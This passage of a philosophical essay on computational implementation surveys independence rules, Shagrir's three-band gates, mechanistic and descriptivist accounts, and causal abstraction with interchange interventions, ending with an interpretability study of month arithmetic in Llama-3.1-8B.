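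Mallah traces the problem to the information that the mapping has available. The pointer shows exactly which of 16 inputs occurred, which is 4 bits, while the answer is only 1 bit. The mapping uses the rest to do the sorting. Mallah therefore proposes two rules of independence:

1. Suppose we know the physical state that maps to a substate's current value, and how the system works. We must not be able to recover the earlier values that controlled that substate, unless the current value is enough to give them away.
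2. The physical variables that map to one substate must not reveal the values of other substates at the same time.

These rules exclude the clock and dial, whose combined state reveals everything. Applied to B2 in the devices so far, they give these results:

| Device | Separate region for B2 | Hides the earlier inputs | Hides B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | yes | yes | yes |
| Wheel | no | no | no |
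| Four memory cells | yes | no | yes |
| Small neural network | yes | no | yes |

The last row is a problem because the network breaks the first rule. When the faces differ, its two units for B2 are at (1,0) or (0,1), depending on which face is smiling, and B2's value of 0 doesn't contain that detail. But unlike the memory cells, the network has already done part of the comparison, since its units are at (0,0) for both kinds of matching pair.

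Mallah says that the rules are sufficient for independence but not necessary, and relaxes them for small physical differences that play no part in the mapping. If B2's wire is at 4.9 volts for two smiles and 5.1 for two frowns, we can group the whole range around 5 volts and test only the information that group membership gives. Each group has to be an unbroken range. The scale still fails, because its "yes" and "no" totals are interleaved in 11 separate ranges. But relaxing the rules doesn't help the network either, because (1,0) and (0,1) lie on opposite sides of (0,0). The rules identify the bearer in the circuit without arbitrary choices, but they seem too strict for even a very small neural network.

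### Do unrealised possibilities matter?

All these accounts depend on what a system would have done in states it never entered. The philosopher Tim Maudlin found this hard to accept in the case of consciousness. He described a computer that handles the one input it receives in a simple way but would need other machinery for any other input. If we disconnect the idle machinery, the computer no longer implements the same computation, but everything that happens in it stays the same. It seems strange that disconnecting idle machinery could remove an experience.

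Mallah answers that idle machinery still obeys the laws of physics. When the forces on a part cancel out, the part would still move if they didn't, and a theory of computation describes such if-then facts. Mallah also considers a computer that never departs from a fixed sequence of states, with an external monitor that would force it back if it did. Although the monitor never intervenes, its presence seems to give the computer the wrong counterfactual behaviour. Mallah leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats its actions as inputs, so the computer still implements a computation closely related to the original.

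Bishop, another critic, imagines replacing the parts of a brain one at a time with devices that play back the outputs the parts would have produced on that occasion. The person would notice nothing, so it seems their consciousness can't have changed, even though the brain no longer responds to other inputs as it should. Mallah objects that consciousness could change without the person noticing. If we instead removed the parts one by one, and by extreme luck the rest of the brain kept receiving the signals it would have received anyway, almost no brain would be left at the end. Most of the consciousness must then have gone, but the person could never have noticed the loss.

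The worry has less force for information than for consciousness, because an experience seems to happen during one run, while the claim that a part carries information was already about a range of inputs. Suppose we replace B2 with a device that plays back 0 during a run on (1,1,1,0). The answer is still correct, and the wire after the device has the same voltages as before. But the device would give 0 whatever the faces were, so on Harding's measure it carries no information about them.

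### Many values in one place

Sprevak argues that separate regions are also unnecessary. Several radio signals can occupy the same space at different frequencies. In a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, pulses travel along the same tube and differ only in timing. Computers also move data during a computation and track it with pointers. Chalmers had already raised this last case. He suggests that we might treat the machine as implementing a more complex CSA with fixed regions, which has a purely mathematical relation to the CSA we're interested in.

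Neural networks raise the same difficulty when they use a *distributed code*, in which many units together hold several values and each unit contributes to more than one. Suppose two units have the values x = B1 + B2 and y = B1 − B2. Neither unit belongs to B2 alone, but a later layer can recover B2 by computing (x − y)/2. An experimenter can raise B2 from 0 to 1 by adding 1 to x and subtracting 1 from y, without knowing or changing B1. The wheel lacked this kind of independence. These units still fail Chalmers's test because B1 and B2 share a region, and they fail Mallah's second rule because together they reveal both values.

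Mallah does allow some values to share the same physical variables. For example, suppose four lamps form a square and exactly one is lit. The lit lamp's row gives B1 and its column gives B2. Both values depend on all four lamps, but swapping the columns changes B2 and leaves B1 the same. Mallah says that B2 "inherits" the column label and "disinherits" the row label, and counts the two values as independent. The rows and columns must be part of the system's own structure or come from the way its parts interact, so numbering a line of lamps as a square isn't enough. The two units don't qualify, because they have no pair of labels that separates B1 from B2 in this way.

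If we treat the combination (x − y)/2 as a part, we need a reason to accept it and reject "the wheel is at one of these eight positions", which is also a combination of physical facts. One possible reason is that B2 is easy to change alone, an idea developed by theories based on interventions and changes of coordinates. Sprevak suggests that what physical features represent helps to decide which of them count as independent parts. Chalmers wanted to keep representation out of the definition because he thought it was too poorly understood.

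## The view that function or content must pick out the parts

Causal organisation can determine which wire carries B2 without determining whether the wire is at 0 or 1. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a gate that meets Chalmers's conditions for two different computations at once, which assign opposite values to its wires. He thinks we should choose between the two by asking what the gate's states represent. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini would instead ask what its parts are for. The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that a system implements a model whenever the model describes it accurately, and that we don't need a deeper definition.

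### One gate, two computations

Shagrir's gate has two input wires and one output wire. Each wire can be high (7–10 volts), medium (4–6 volts) or low (0–3 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe the gate with 0s and 1s, we have to group the medium band with one of its neighbours. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case:

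| Inputs | Output | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if medium counts as 0 and OR if medium counts as 1. In the fourth row, the same voltages put all three wires at 0 on one grouping and at 1 on the other.

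In Curtis-Trudel's 5-volt circuit, the AND and OR readings only swap the labels. In a circuit with three voltage bands, the two readings group the voltages into states differently, so going from low to medium changes the wire's state on one reading but not on the other. Since a bearer is a substate, the same wire has different bearers on the two readings.

Both readings use unbroken ranges of voltage and correctly predict the gate's output for inputs it has never received. Neither needs the freedom that Putnam used to group the states of the rock. Shagrir accepts that very few systems implement any given complex computation, and claims only that some implement more than one. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, he also considers a stricter rule from Matthias Scheutz, who takes the groupings from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, and allows a system to implement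 only computations no more complex than the one that captures its whole causal structure. The gate passes this test because its full structure is a three-valued table from which both AND and OR follow.

Shagrir adds a second three-band gate to get a device that adds two binary digits on one reading and consists of two OR gates on the other. Another of his gates computes AND on both readings. When both inputs are at medium, its output is too, so it takes 0 and 0 to 0 on one reading and 1 and 1 to 1 on the other. So we can know that a gate computes AND without knowing which values are on its wires. Shagrir argues that if implementing the right computation were enough for having a mind, a system made of such gates could have two minds at once. Chalmers accepts that a piece of matter might have more than one mind, and isn't much troubled by it.

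We can make the matching circuit ambiguous in the same way by building it from three copies of a gate whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if exactly one input is low, and medium otherwise. If medium counts as 1, each gate outputs 1 exactly when its inputs are equal, so the circuit does the matching task. If medium counts as 0, each gate computes AND, so the circuit outputs 1 only when all four inputs are 1. Suppose a camera sets each of A3 and A4 to low for a frown, medium for a slight smile and high for a grin. Two frowns then put B2's wire at medium, which counts as 1 on the matching reading, because the faces match, and as 0 on the AND reading, because they aren't both grinning.

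Changing the wire's voltage doesn't settle which reading is correct. Suppose the first pair puts B1 at medium, and the faces are a frown and a slight smile, so that B2 and C are low. If an experimenter raises B2 to medium, C rises to medium too. On the matching reading, B2 and C have both changed from 0 to 1, while on the AND reading both have stayed at 0. Both readings predict the result correctly, as they do for every other setting of the wires.

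### What the states represent

Shagrir uses cases like these to argue for a *semantic view* of computation, on which content helps to determine what a system computes. His argument has four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify the system by what it computes, we may count one of these automata in one context and another in a different context.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
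4. The contents of the system's states determine this, at least in part.

To support the second step, Shagrir compares his adding device with one that can only add. If two people used these devices for addition, we would ignore the pair of OR gates in the first and say that both devices carry out the same computation. If the first device's owner later used it for a task that depended on the OR gates, we would classify the device differently.

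In the fourth step, Shagrir returns to the single gate. The relevant computation is AND if low and medium both represent zero and high represents one, and OR if low represents zero and medium and high both represent one. The contents themselves don't matter, provided they group the bands in the same way. For example, the gate would still compute AND if low and medium both meant "apple" and high meant "orange". Shagrir doesn't define implementation in terms of content. In his view, the gate implements both AND and OR whatever its states represent, and content only determines which computation is relevant.

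*Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) objects that we can define almost any standard example of a computing system without mentioning representations. Shagrir agrees that we can describe an OR gate this way. But such a description doesn't explain why the gate computes OR rather than AND in a particular device.

The threat of circularity is more serious. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, holds that computational states are defined by their functional properties, not their content. One of his reasons, which Shagrir quotes, is that some philosophers hope to use the brain's computations to explain how its states represent anything. If we need content to identify those computations, the explanation assumes part of what it was supposed to explain.

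Shagrir replies that a theory of content may appeal to computations as long as it explains, in non-semantic terms, the contents that pick out those computations. He also doubts that scientists who study the brain are trying to reduce content to something else, since many of them describe computations in semantic terms from the start.

Whether this reply avoids circularity depends on where the content comes from. In the face circuit, the meanings of the voltages on A3 and A4 could come from the camera's relation to faces, which doesn't depend on what the gates compute. If so, we can group the bands by those meanings and then apply the same grouping to B2.

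Using content to pick out the parts is harder when the ambiguity is inside the system. Shagrir describes two automata that classify a system's inputs and outputs the same way but differ in whether an internal physical state counts as one state or two. He would count it as one if it has a single content, and as two if its variants have different contents. But an internal state isn't connected directly to a sensor, such as a camera, that could settle its content. If it gets its content from its role in the computation, we need to know the computation first, and that is circular because the content was supposed to tell us which computation it is. To avoid this, we would need a theory that gives internal states content in some other way.

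A researcher who holds the semantic view would decide what the system represents before looking for the part that represents it. This risks basing the grouping on the researcher's own labels. Suppose one team trains a probe on B2's wire to detect whether the faces match, counting any smile as a smile, and another trains one to detect whether both are grinning. Both probes can be right every time, because the wire is low exactly when one face frowns and the other doesn't, and high exactly when both grin. The wire carries both pieces of information, so neither result shows which one the system uses.

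### What the parts are for

Piccinini's *mechanistic account* is based instead on what the parts of a mechanism do and what they are for (their *teleological functions*). The function of a laptop, for example, depends on how it contributes to the goals of its designer or user. To find out which computation a gate carries out, we may have to consider where its inputs come from and what its outputs affect. Piccinini thinks we needn't look far. The relevant surroundings might be the keyboard and display in a computer, or sensory receptors and muscle fibres in an animal.

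Suppose Shagrir's AND/OR gate controls an arm that moves when the output is high and stays still when it is medium or low. Medium and low outputs have the same effect on the arm, so we can tell, without referring to content, that the gate computes AND.

Shagrir objects that this works only because the arm has two states. If we look more closely, we might find that a medium output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. The gate then computes AND if only the large movement counts as movement, and OR if any movement does. Looking further out, at whether the arm reaches an apple, might not settle the question, because the smaller movement might reach small apples. Shagrir also doesn't want to define movement by its exact physical properties. He points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that a robot with a metal arm could then never carry out the same computation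 as a human with a biological one.

The same problem seems to arise for content. The camera's three voltages could mean "frown", "slight smile" and "grin", which are three different contents. To get two groups, we need a reason to say that medium means only "smiling", or only "not grinning". In his examples, Shagrir stipulates that medium has the same content as one of its neighbours. A theory of content might supply a reason in real cases, but until one does, the semantic view has no clear advantage on this point.

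Shagrir's second argument, which he calls tentative, is about cases where content and function pick out different computations. Suppose that low represents apples, medium and high represent oranges, and the arm moves only when the output is high. We need OR to explain how the device sorts fruit, but AND to explain when the arm moves. If Piccinini accepts the first explanation as computational, then content has determined which computation counts. If he rejects it, he has to reject much of what scientists call computational explanation, including accounts of how the visual system detects edges.

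This shows that the functional grouping isn't always the one we need, but not that the semantic grouping is *the* computation, since Shagrir allows that AND may explain the movement of the arm. It seems simpler to say that the gate has two correct computational descriptions and that the choice between them depends on what we want to explain. When we claim that a part carries a representation, we should then say which behaviour the claim is meant to explain.

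Other philosophers who favour the mechanistic account try to define computations without referring to the system's surroundings. According to *Miscomputing Individualistically*, we can separate Piccinini's theory from his claim that the surroundings matter. Shagrir discusses two such proposals. Joe Dewhurst identifies the computation with the physical mechanism, including its three voltage bands. Dimitri Coelho Mollo identifies it with the three-valued pattern, whatever physical states realise it. Both treat AND and OR as further interpretations, which may depend on content, and don't choose between them.

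So function alone may give us the three-valued table, but it doesn't give us AND or OR. Shagrir objects that this makes it too hard for two devices to carry out the same computation. If a factory made sensors that all did their job by computing AND, and some turned out to distinguish an extra voltage band that had no effect on the job, Coelho Mollo would have to say that those sensors carry out a different computation. Dewhurst admits that his view might imply that no two systems are ever computationally equivalent, and says he is unsure how best to respond.

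*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* proposes another way to do without content, which is to define the computation by the nearest function, whether or not we take the surroundings into account. For the gate that controls an arm, this might mean considering only its effect on the arm and ignoring the apples. But we would still have to decide whether a small movement counts.

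On the functional approach, a researcher would trace a signal to whatever uses it. Suppose we connect C in the face circuit to a lamp that lights at 4 volts or more. The lamp then lights whenever the machine should answer yes in the matching task, so medium counts as 1. If the lamp needs 7 volts, it lights only when all four inputs are high, and medium counts as 0. We have to trace the signal from B2 all the way to the lamp, because the next gate responds differently to each of the three bands. If the lamp has a dimmer, we face Shagrir's problem again.

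### Accurate description

Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, argues that a computational model is a set of instructions for moving between states, and that a system implements the model just in case it reliably does what the instructions say. He calls this view *descriptivism*. To state it precisely, he converts each model into a list of four items, ⟨S, I, δ, s₀⟩:

- S is the set of possible states.
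- I is the set of possible inputs.
- δ is a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input.
- s₀ is the initial state, if the model has one.

The model describes a system accurately if the system can be in every state in S, can receive every input in I, and would go into state δ(s, i) if it received input i while in state s. The system must also begin in s₀ unless something interferes with it or it malfunctions.

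These conditions resemble Chalmers's, except that a model's states need not be abstract. Rescorla's example is a lift with buttons for opening and closing the door and for going up and down. Its four states combine an open or closed door with the first or second floor. An engineer asked to build a machine that implements this model builds a stationary cabin with a red light inside. The light goes off when someone presses "up" with the door closed, and comes on when someone presses "down". If "light on" corresponds to "first floor" and "light off" to "second floor", the cabin has the causal pattern that the model requires. But it doesn't carry out the instructions, because it can't travel between floors.

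One could defend the causal view by adding a requirement that the system actually move between floors. Rescorla replies that the matching causal pattern would then add nothing to this requirement.

Some models mention content, which is what a system's states represent. For example, a textbook machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers has an instruction to divide the number in one register (a memory location) by the number in another and store the remainder. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Each machine has "115" and "20" in its registers and stores "15". In base 10 this is correct, because 115 divided by 20 leaves 15. In base 13 the same numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, but 187 divided by 26 leaves 5, not 18. Only the first machine follows the instruction,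 although the same causes and effects occur in both.

Rescorla thinks that content matters for some models but not others. The lift implements its model even though its states don't represent anything, so he rejects the view that all computation involves representation. Curtis-Trudel similarly treats causal and representational groupings as suited to different questions. If one chip needs fewer operations than another to compute the same function, the explanation may lie in the basic instructions each supports, which we can describe as a causal pattern. To distinguish the machines in the two societies, we need to consider what their numerals represent.

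On this approach, the AND model and the OR model can both be true of the three-band gate, because a description can be accurate without being complete. The gate therefore isn't a paradox. Someone who says that a wire is at 1 just has to specify which model they mean.

In Rescorla's view, a model has no conditions for implementation until people use it to describe something, but this does not make computation subjective. He compares a model to a recipe. "Add salt" means something only because of how we use the words, but once the meaning is fixed, whether a cook has added salt is an objective matter.

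Descriptivism may not answer the triviality arguments, since Rescorla doesn't define implementation in simpler terms. He also relies on our ability to tell which four-part description goes with a given model, without analysing it. He replies that scientists use "force", "virus" and "interest rate" without reductive definitions. He adds that Chalmers leaves a similar step unexplained when he translates other models into combinatorial-state automata.

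Descriptivism blocks triviality for some models. Searle's wall can't implement the lift model because it can't travel between floors, and it can't implement the divisor machine unless it represents numbers. But descriptivism doesn't block triviality for the circuit model, because all there is to B2 being 1 in that model is how B2 depends on A3 and A4 and affects C. Rescorla accepts that he needs other philosophers' restrictions for such abstract states. His account already includes the strong conditionals, and he can also require separate parts, natural groupings and perhaps a uniform mechanism behind each transition. He doesn't claim that these restrictions answer every triviality worry, and he thinks nobody else has answered them all either.

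His defence of undefined notions therefore seems sound, but the borrowed restrictions, not that defence, exclude the casing and the wheel. Rescorla suggests that the requirement of natural groupings could come from the ordinary use of a model, because people who use it don't have strange groupings in mind. This is plausible for digital circuits, where engineers have settled conventions. It helps less when a researcher proposes that a combination of units in a neural network, such as (x − y)/2, carries B2. If nobody has described networks that way before, we have no established use by which to judge whether the combination is natural.

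Descriptivism requires us to say exactly what a model claims before we look for its parts. Rescorla points out that "register" can mean either a fixed physical location or an address whose physical location changes while the machine runs. Textbooks often don't specify which, and he thinks there may be no correct reading until someone stipulates one. So if we look for B2 in one fixed group of units and don't find it, we have ruled out a model that puts it there, but not one that lets it move.

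## The view that interventions identify the bearer

Rescorla tells us to state what a model claims before we look for its parts, but he gives no procedure for finding them in a system that nobody has yet described in the model's terms. Geiger and colleagues offer one. We can change something in the system, let it run, and translate the result into the terms of an algorithm. We can also translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. If both routes give the same result for every change we consider, the system implements the algorithm, and the parts we changed carry the algorithm's values.

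To use this test, we must write both the system and the algorithm as *causal models*. A causal model lists variables and gives each one a rule that sets its value based on other variables. The matching circuit is already in this form. For a Turing machine, we can treat each square of the tape at each time step as a variable. For a brain, someone has to choose the variables first, and Geiger and colleagues accept that any precise claim about what a brain implements depends on such a description.

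### Two routes to one result

The condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

- L is the detailed, low-level model, and H is the simpler, high-level one.
- i is an intervention on L, and L_i is L with that intervention in place.
- Run gives the total state of a model once every variable has its value.
- τ (tau) translates total states of L into total states of H.
- ω (omega) translates interventions on L into interventions on H.

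The equation must hold for every i in a chosen set of interventions. The translations may leave some states and interventions of L without a counterpart, but they must cover every state of H and every chosen intervention on H.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the small neural network for the matching task, where L is the network and H is the circuit. The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output. Its units use the function max(0, n), known as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. The first layer has the two units already described for the second pair, here called h3 and h4, and two like them for the first pair:

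h1 = max(0, A1 − A2), h2 = max(0, A2 − A1), h3 = max(0, A3 − A4), h4 = max(0, A4 − A3).

Let p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4. Then p is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for the second pair. The units of the second layer are max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

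We read an output of 0 as "yes" (C = 1) and anything above 0 as "no" (C = 0). The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99. This must be a slip, because Y would then be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer no. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a longer technical paper, subtracts the matching terms in its formula for a larger network of the same design.

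| Input | First layer | Second layer | Y | Translation (B1, B2, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,0) | (0,0,1,0) | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,0,1,0) | (1,0,1,0) | (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the second row, |p − q| is 0 and the subtraction gives −1.98, which the last max turns into 0.

Suppose we give the network (1,1,1,0) but set h3 and h4 to 0, the values they have when two faces match. All eight units are then 0, Y is 0, and the network's total state translates to (1,1,1,0,1,1,1). We can also translate the intervention first and then apply it to the circuit. Setting h3 and h4 to 0 translates to setting B2 to 1. As before, this makes C equal to 1, so the circuit's total state is also (1,1,1,0,1,1,1).

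This was an *interchange intervention*, because it gave part of the network the value it would have had on a different input. The input we run the network on is the *base*, and the input that supplies the new value is the *source*.

### Giving each variable its own group

The translation in this example assigns each circuit variable its own group of network variables, and no two groups overlap. B1 goes with h1 and h2, and B2 with h3 and h4. A separate map for each group turns the group's values into a value of the corresponding circuit variable. The second layer has no counterpart in the circuit, so we ignore it. If the condition holds for all interventions that set whole groups, the circuit is a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

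Only four cases need checking, because Y depends on the first layer only through p and q, each of which is 0 or 1. Y is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they differ. So C is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, whether p and q got their values from the inputs or from an experimenter. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues check a version with three shapes, which has 81 possible inputs. These inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two, and they use code to confirm that the condition holds for every combination.

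An experimenter may not set the units to just any values. Suppose we set h3 and h4 both to 1 on input (1,1,1,0). Then q is 2, so Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network answers no, although we might expect B2 to count as 1 and the network to answer yes because the two units are equal. No input could have produced this combination, because A3 − A4 and A4 − A3 can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues allow the map to leave such values undefined, since constructive abstraction concerns only what happens in the model across its inputs. The network therefore passes, but we learn nothing from this about how it would behave in states it never normally reaches.

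We also have less freedom in labelling than under the simple mapping account. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues construct the map for an intermediate group by running the network and the algorithm on the same input and pairing the group's values with the variable's value. If two inputs give the group the same values but the variable different ones, the alignment fails. For example, we can't align B2 with the output unit, because Y is 0 on both (1,1,1,1) and (1,0,1,0), while B2 is 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

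The metal casing passes this labelling step because it never repeats a state. But interventions rule out both the casing and the lamp, since neither affects C. They also rule out the wheel, which has no separate part for B2. They do not rule out the small network, although it breaks one of Mallah's rules.

The four memory cells with their printed list of answers also pass this test, as they passed Schiller's swapping test, even though only our mapping compares the faces. So the test can count a copy of the raw inputs as a bearer for B2, provided that whatever comes later treats the copies in the right way.

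Geiger and colleagues suggest that a low-level part inherits its content from the variable it implements. If the inputs stand for facial expressions, h3 and h4 together represent whether the expressions match. On this view, once we know the pair's causal role and what the inputs and outputs mean, we don't need to ask separately what the pair represents.

### When no group of variables will do

Some systems carry a value in a way that no grouping can separate. The paper gives a second circuit for the matching task, with the same inputs and output but different variables in the middle:

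- D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise.
- C copies D2.

D1 always has the value that B1 would have, and D2 already holds the final answer. No single wire carries the verdict on the second pair, but we can work it out from D1 and D2, because the verdict is "match" exactly when they agree.

| Input | D1 | D2 | Do D1 and D2 agree? | Second pair |
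|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | no | differ |
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 1 | yes | match |
| (1,0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | no | differ |

A *translation* is a reversible change from one set of variables to another, so it loses no information. Here it keeps the inputs, D1, and C unchanged and replaces D2 with a variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 agree. The result is the original circuit, with D1 as B1 and the new variable as B2.

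Interventions become more complicated. To set B1 to 0, we fix D1 at 0. But if we did only that, we would also change whether D1 and D2 agree, and so change B2. To leave B2 alone, we have to give D2 a new rule as well. D2 must be 0 when A3 equals A4 and 1 when they differ, which is the negation of "A3 equals A4". On input (1,1,1,0), this makes D2 and C equal to 1. The original circuit also answers 1 on that input if we set B1 to 0, because both verdicts are then "differ". (The paper's own recipe for this intervention fixes D1 at 1 and makes D2 equal to "A3 equals A4", but that sets B1 to 1.)

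If we had already set B2 to 1, the new rule for D2 would be different, since D2 would then have to be 0 whatever the faces were. So the operation that sets B1 to 0 has to take the current rules and return new ones, and can't be a fixed list of new values. Geiger and colleagues call this an *interventional*. They require the set of these operations to behave like ordinary interventions, so that we can set B1 and B2 in either order and setting one leaves the other undisturbed.

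Under the full definition, a system implements an algorithm if some permitted translation of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we permit. If we permit all of them, almost any network implements any algorithm.

In the second circuit, D1 has the right value for the verdict on the shapes on every input, but changing D1 alone has no effect on C, so D1 is in the same position as the lamp. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we have to think of the bearer in terms of operations on the circuit. They say that, in a sense, the circuit represents the shapes as the same when A1 and A2 are both 1, because setting B1 to 1 then leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged. Setting B1 to 0 overrides the effect of A1 and A2 and changes the answer.

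This stretches the idea of a bearer a long way. When we replace D2's rule, we supply the comparison of A3 with A4 ourselves, so we should expect the circuit to give the answer we wanted. Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people would deny that the second circuit implements the first, but they keep their definition and attribute this intuition to our standards for good explanations. They argue that if we only want to control a system on a fixed set of inputs, a translation gives us all the control we need. The translation may still be a poor guide to what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

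A gentler kind of translation is enough for the distributed code described earlier, in which two units have the values x = B1 + B2 and y = B1 − B2. Take (1,1,1,0) as the base, where B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, and (1,0,1,1) as the source, where B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. We want to bring over only B2. The base has (x, y) = (1, 1) and the source has (1, −1). Copying x changes nothing, and copying y brings over B1 as well. But suppose we measure the same two values along axes at 45 degrees to the originals:

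r1 = (x + y)/√2 and r2 = (x − y)/√2.

The base is now (√2, 0) and the source is (0, √2). If we copy only r2, we get (√2, √2), which is (2, 0) in the original coordinates. The two units have these values when B1 and B2 are both 1. The bearer of B2 is therefore a direction in the space of the two units. This direction passes the present test after a change of axes, although it failed Chalmers's test.

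### Searching for the right directions

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which axes to use. *Distributed alignment search* finds them by trial and correction:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, such as B2, a place in the network, such as one layer, and the number of dimensions to search for.
2. Choose a base input and a source input. Use the algorithm to work out what the answer to the base should be if B2 had its value from the source.
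3. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at the chosen place.
4. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates, replace the chosen number of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
5. Let the network finish its run on the base with the altered activations, and compare its output with the algorithm's.
6. Adjust the rotation to reduce the disagreement, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

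The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, so the search only looks for a description of the network and doesn't retrain it. Researchers then test the rotation on pairs that they didn't use in the search. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap in the fourth step as

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where h_o is the list of activations from the base and h_c is the list from the source. The columns of the matrix R are the directions that the search has found, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Multiplying by Rᵀ measures how far a list of activations extends along each of these directions. The formula removes the base's amounts, puts in the source's, and leaves everything else alone.

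*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap does nothing and the measure is ordinary accuracy on the task. For other pairs, we need to compare the score with that of a swap that has no effect. In the matching task, this baseline is 50%, because B2 has the same value in the source and the base for half of all random pairs, and the correct answer for those pairs is the one the network would give anyway.

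The exact condition requires 100% agreement, which trained networks rarely reach. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore also define *approximate abstraction*, which averages the agreement over many interventions and accepts the algorithm if the average is above a cutoff. An earlier proposal, which they cite, uses the worst disagreement instead. The choice matters because an average of 95% could come from scattered errors or from complete failure on one kind of input.

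Imperfect agreement also makes room for misrepresentation. Suppose a trained network treats one mismatched pair as a match and so answers wrongly. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair. But we could write down another algorithm with a variable B2*, which is just like B2 except that it counts this pair as a match. The network implements that algorithm perfectly, and judged by B2* it has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we prioritize some abstractions over others that may be more accurate. They suggest that B2 might deserve priority because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. We can't establish from the swaps alone that the network made a mistake, so Harding's third condition requires more than interventions.

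The first important result with this method, reported in 2023, was for the matching task. Some psychologists had argued that tasks like this need a symbolic architecture and that neural networks wouldn't generalise in the right way. Geiger and colleagues report that networks with standard training did learn to generalise this way, provided that the inputs were distributed patterns. They then looked for B1 and B2 inside the trained network. They found no sets of units that worked as the variables, but after they rotated one layer's activations, the circuit was a constructive abstraction of the network. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, inspecting the weights gives no insight into whether the network implements the algorithm.

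### Which month is six months after August?

Feucht and colleagues used the method to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model could move six places round a cycle of 12 months, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. The cycle was a natural guess because other researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations.

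The questions covered months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to twice the length of the cycle. They also included ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. For offsets within one cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most of its errors came when the answer went past the end of the cycle, as in two months after December.

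A language model of this kind keeps a list of activations, called the *residual stream*, for each word or word fragment of its input. Each layer adds to the values in this list in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. The researchers searched the residual stream at the last position of the question, after every step, for three variables: the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. They searched separately for each task, using up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums.

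For example, the base might be "two months after April" and the source "six months after October". If the swap replaces only the starting month, the model should answer "December", which is not the right answer to either question.

Just before the layer 18 MLP, swaps of the starting point and of the offset both worked more than 95% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. Just after it, the success rate for swaps of the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the resulting month worked almost every time. The same pattern appeared for ordinary sums. This MLP seems to combine the two inputs, and the model no longer seems to use them separately afterwards.

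However, a perfect score for "resulting month" doesn't show that the directions carry a month. If they carried the sum 14 and later layers converted it to a month, swapping them into another question would also make the model answer "February". The search on month questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because both predict the same answer to every question in the task.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model was using sums by moving activations from one task to another. If it was, moving activations from "6+8=" into a month question should have made it answer "February". These transfers worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three cyclic tasks, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. They also moved activations from "six months after August" into a sum. The model then output the predicted number, 14, or that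 number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the transfer never made it output a month. Questions whose sums were 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is September.

This is good evidence that the directions carry a sum at layer 18. When the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transferred activations still gave the correct sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time. In those cases the bearer carried the correct sum, and the model made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

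Probes could find the circle of months at the position of the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last position they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined its inputs. So the addition at layer 18 doesn't appear to use the circle.

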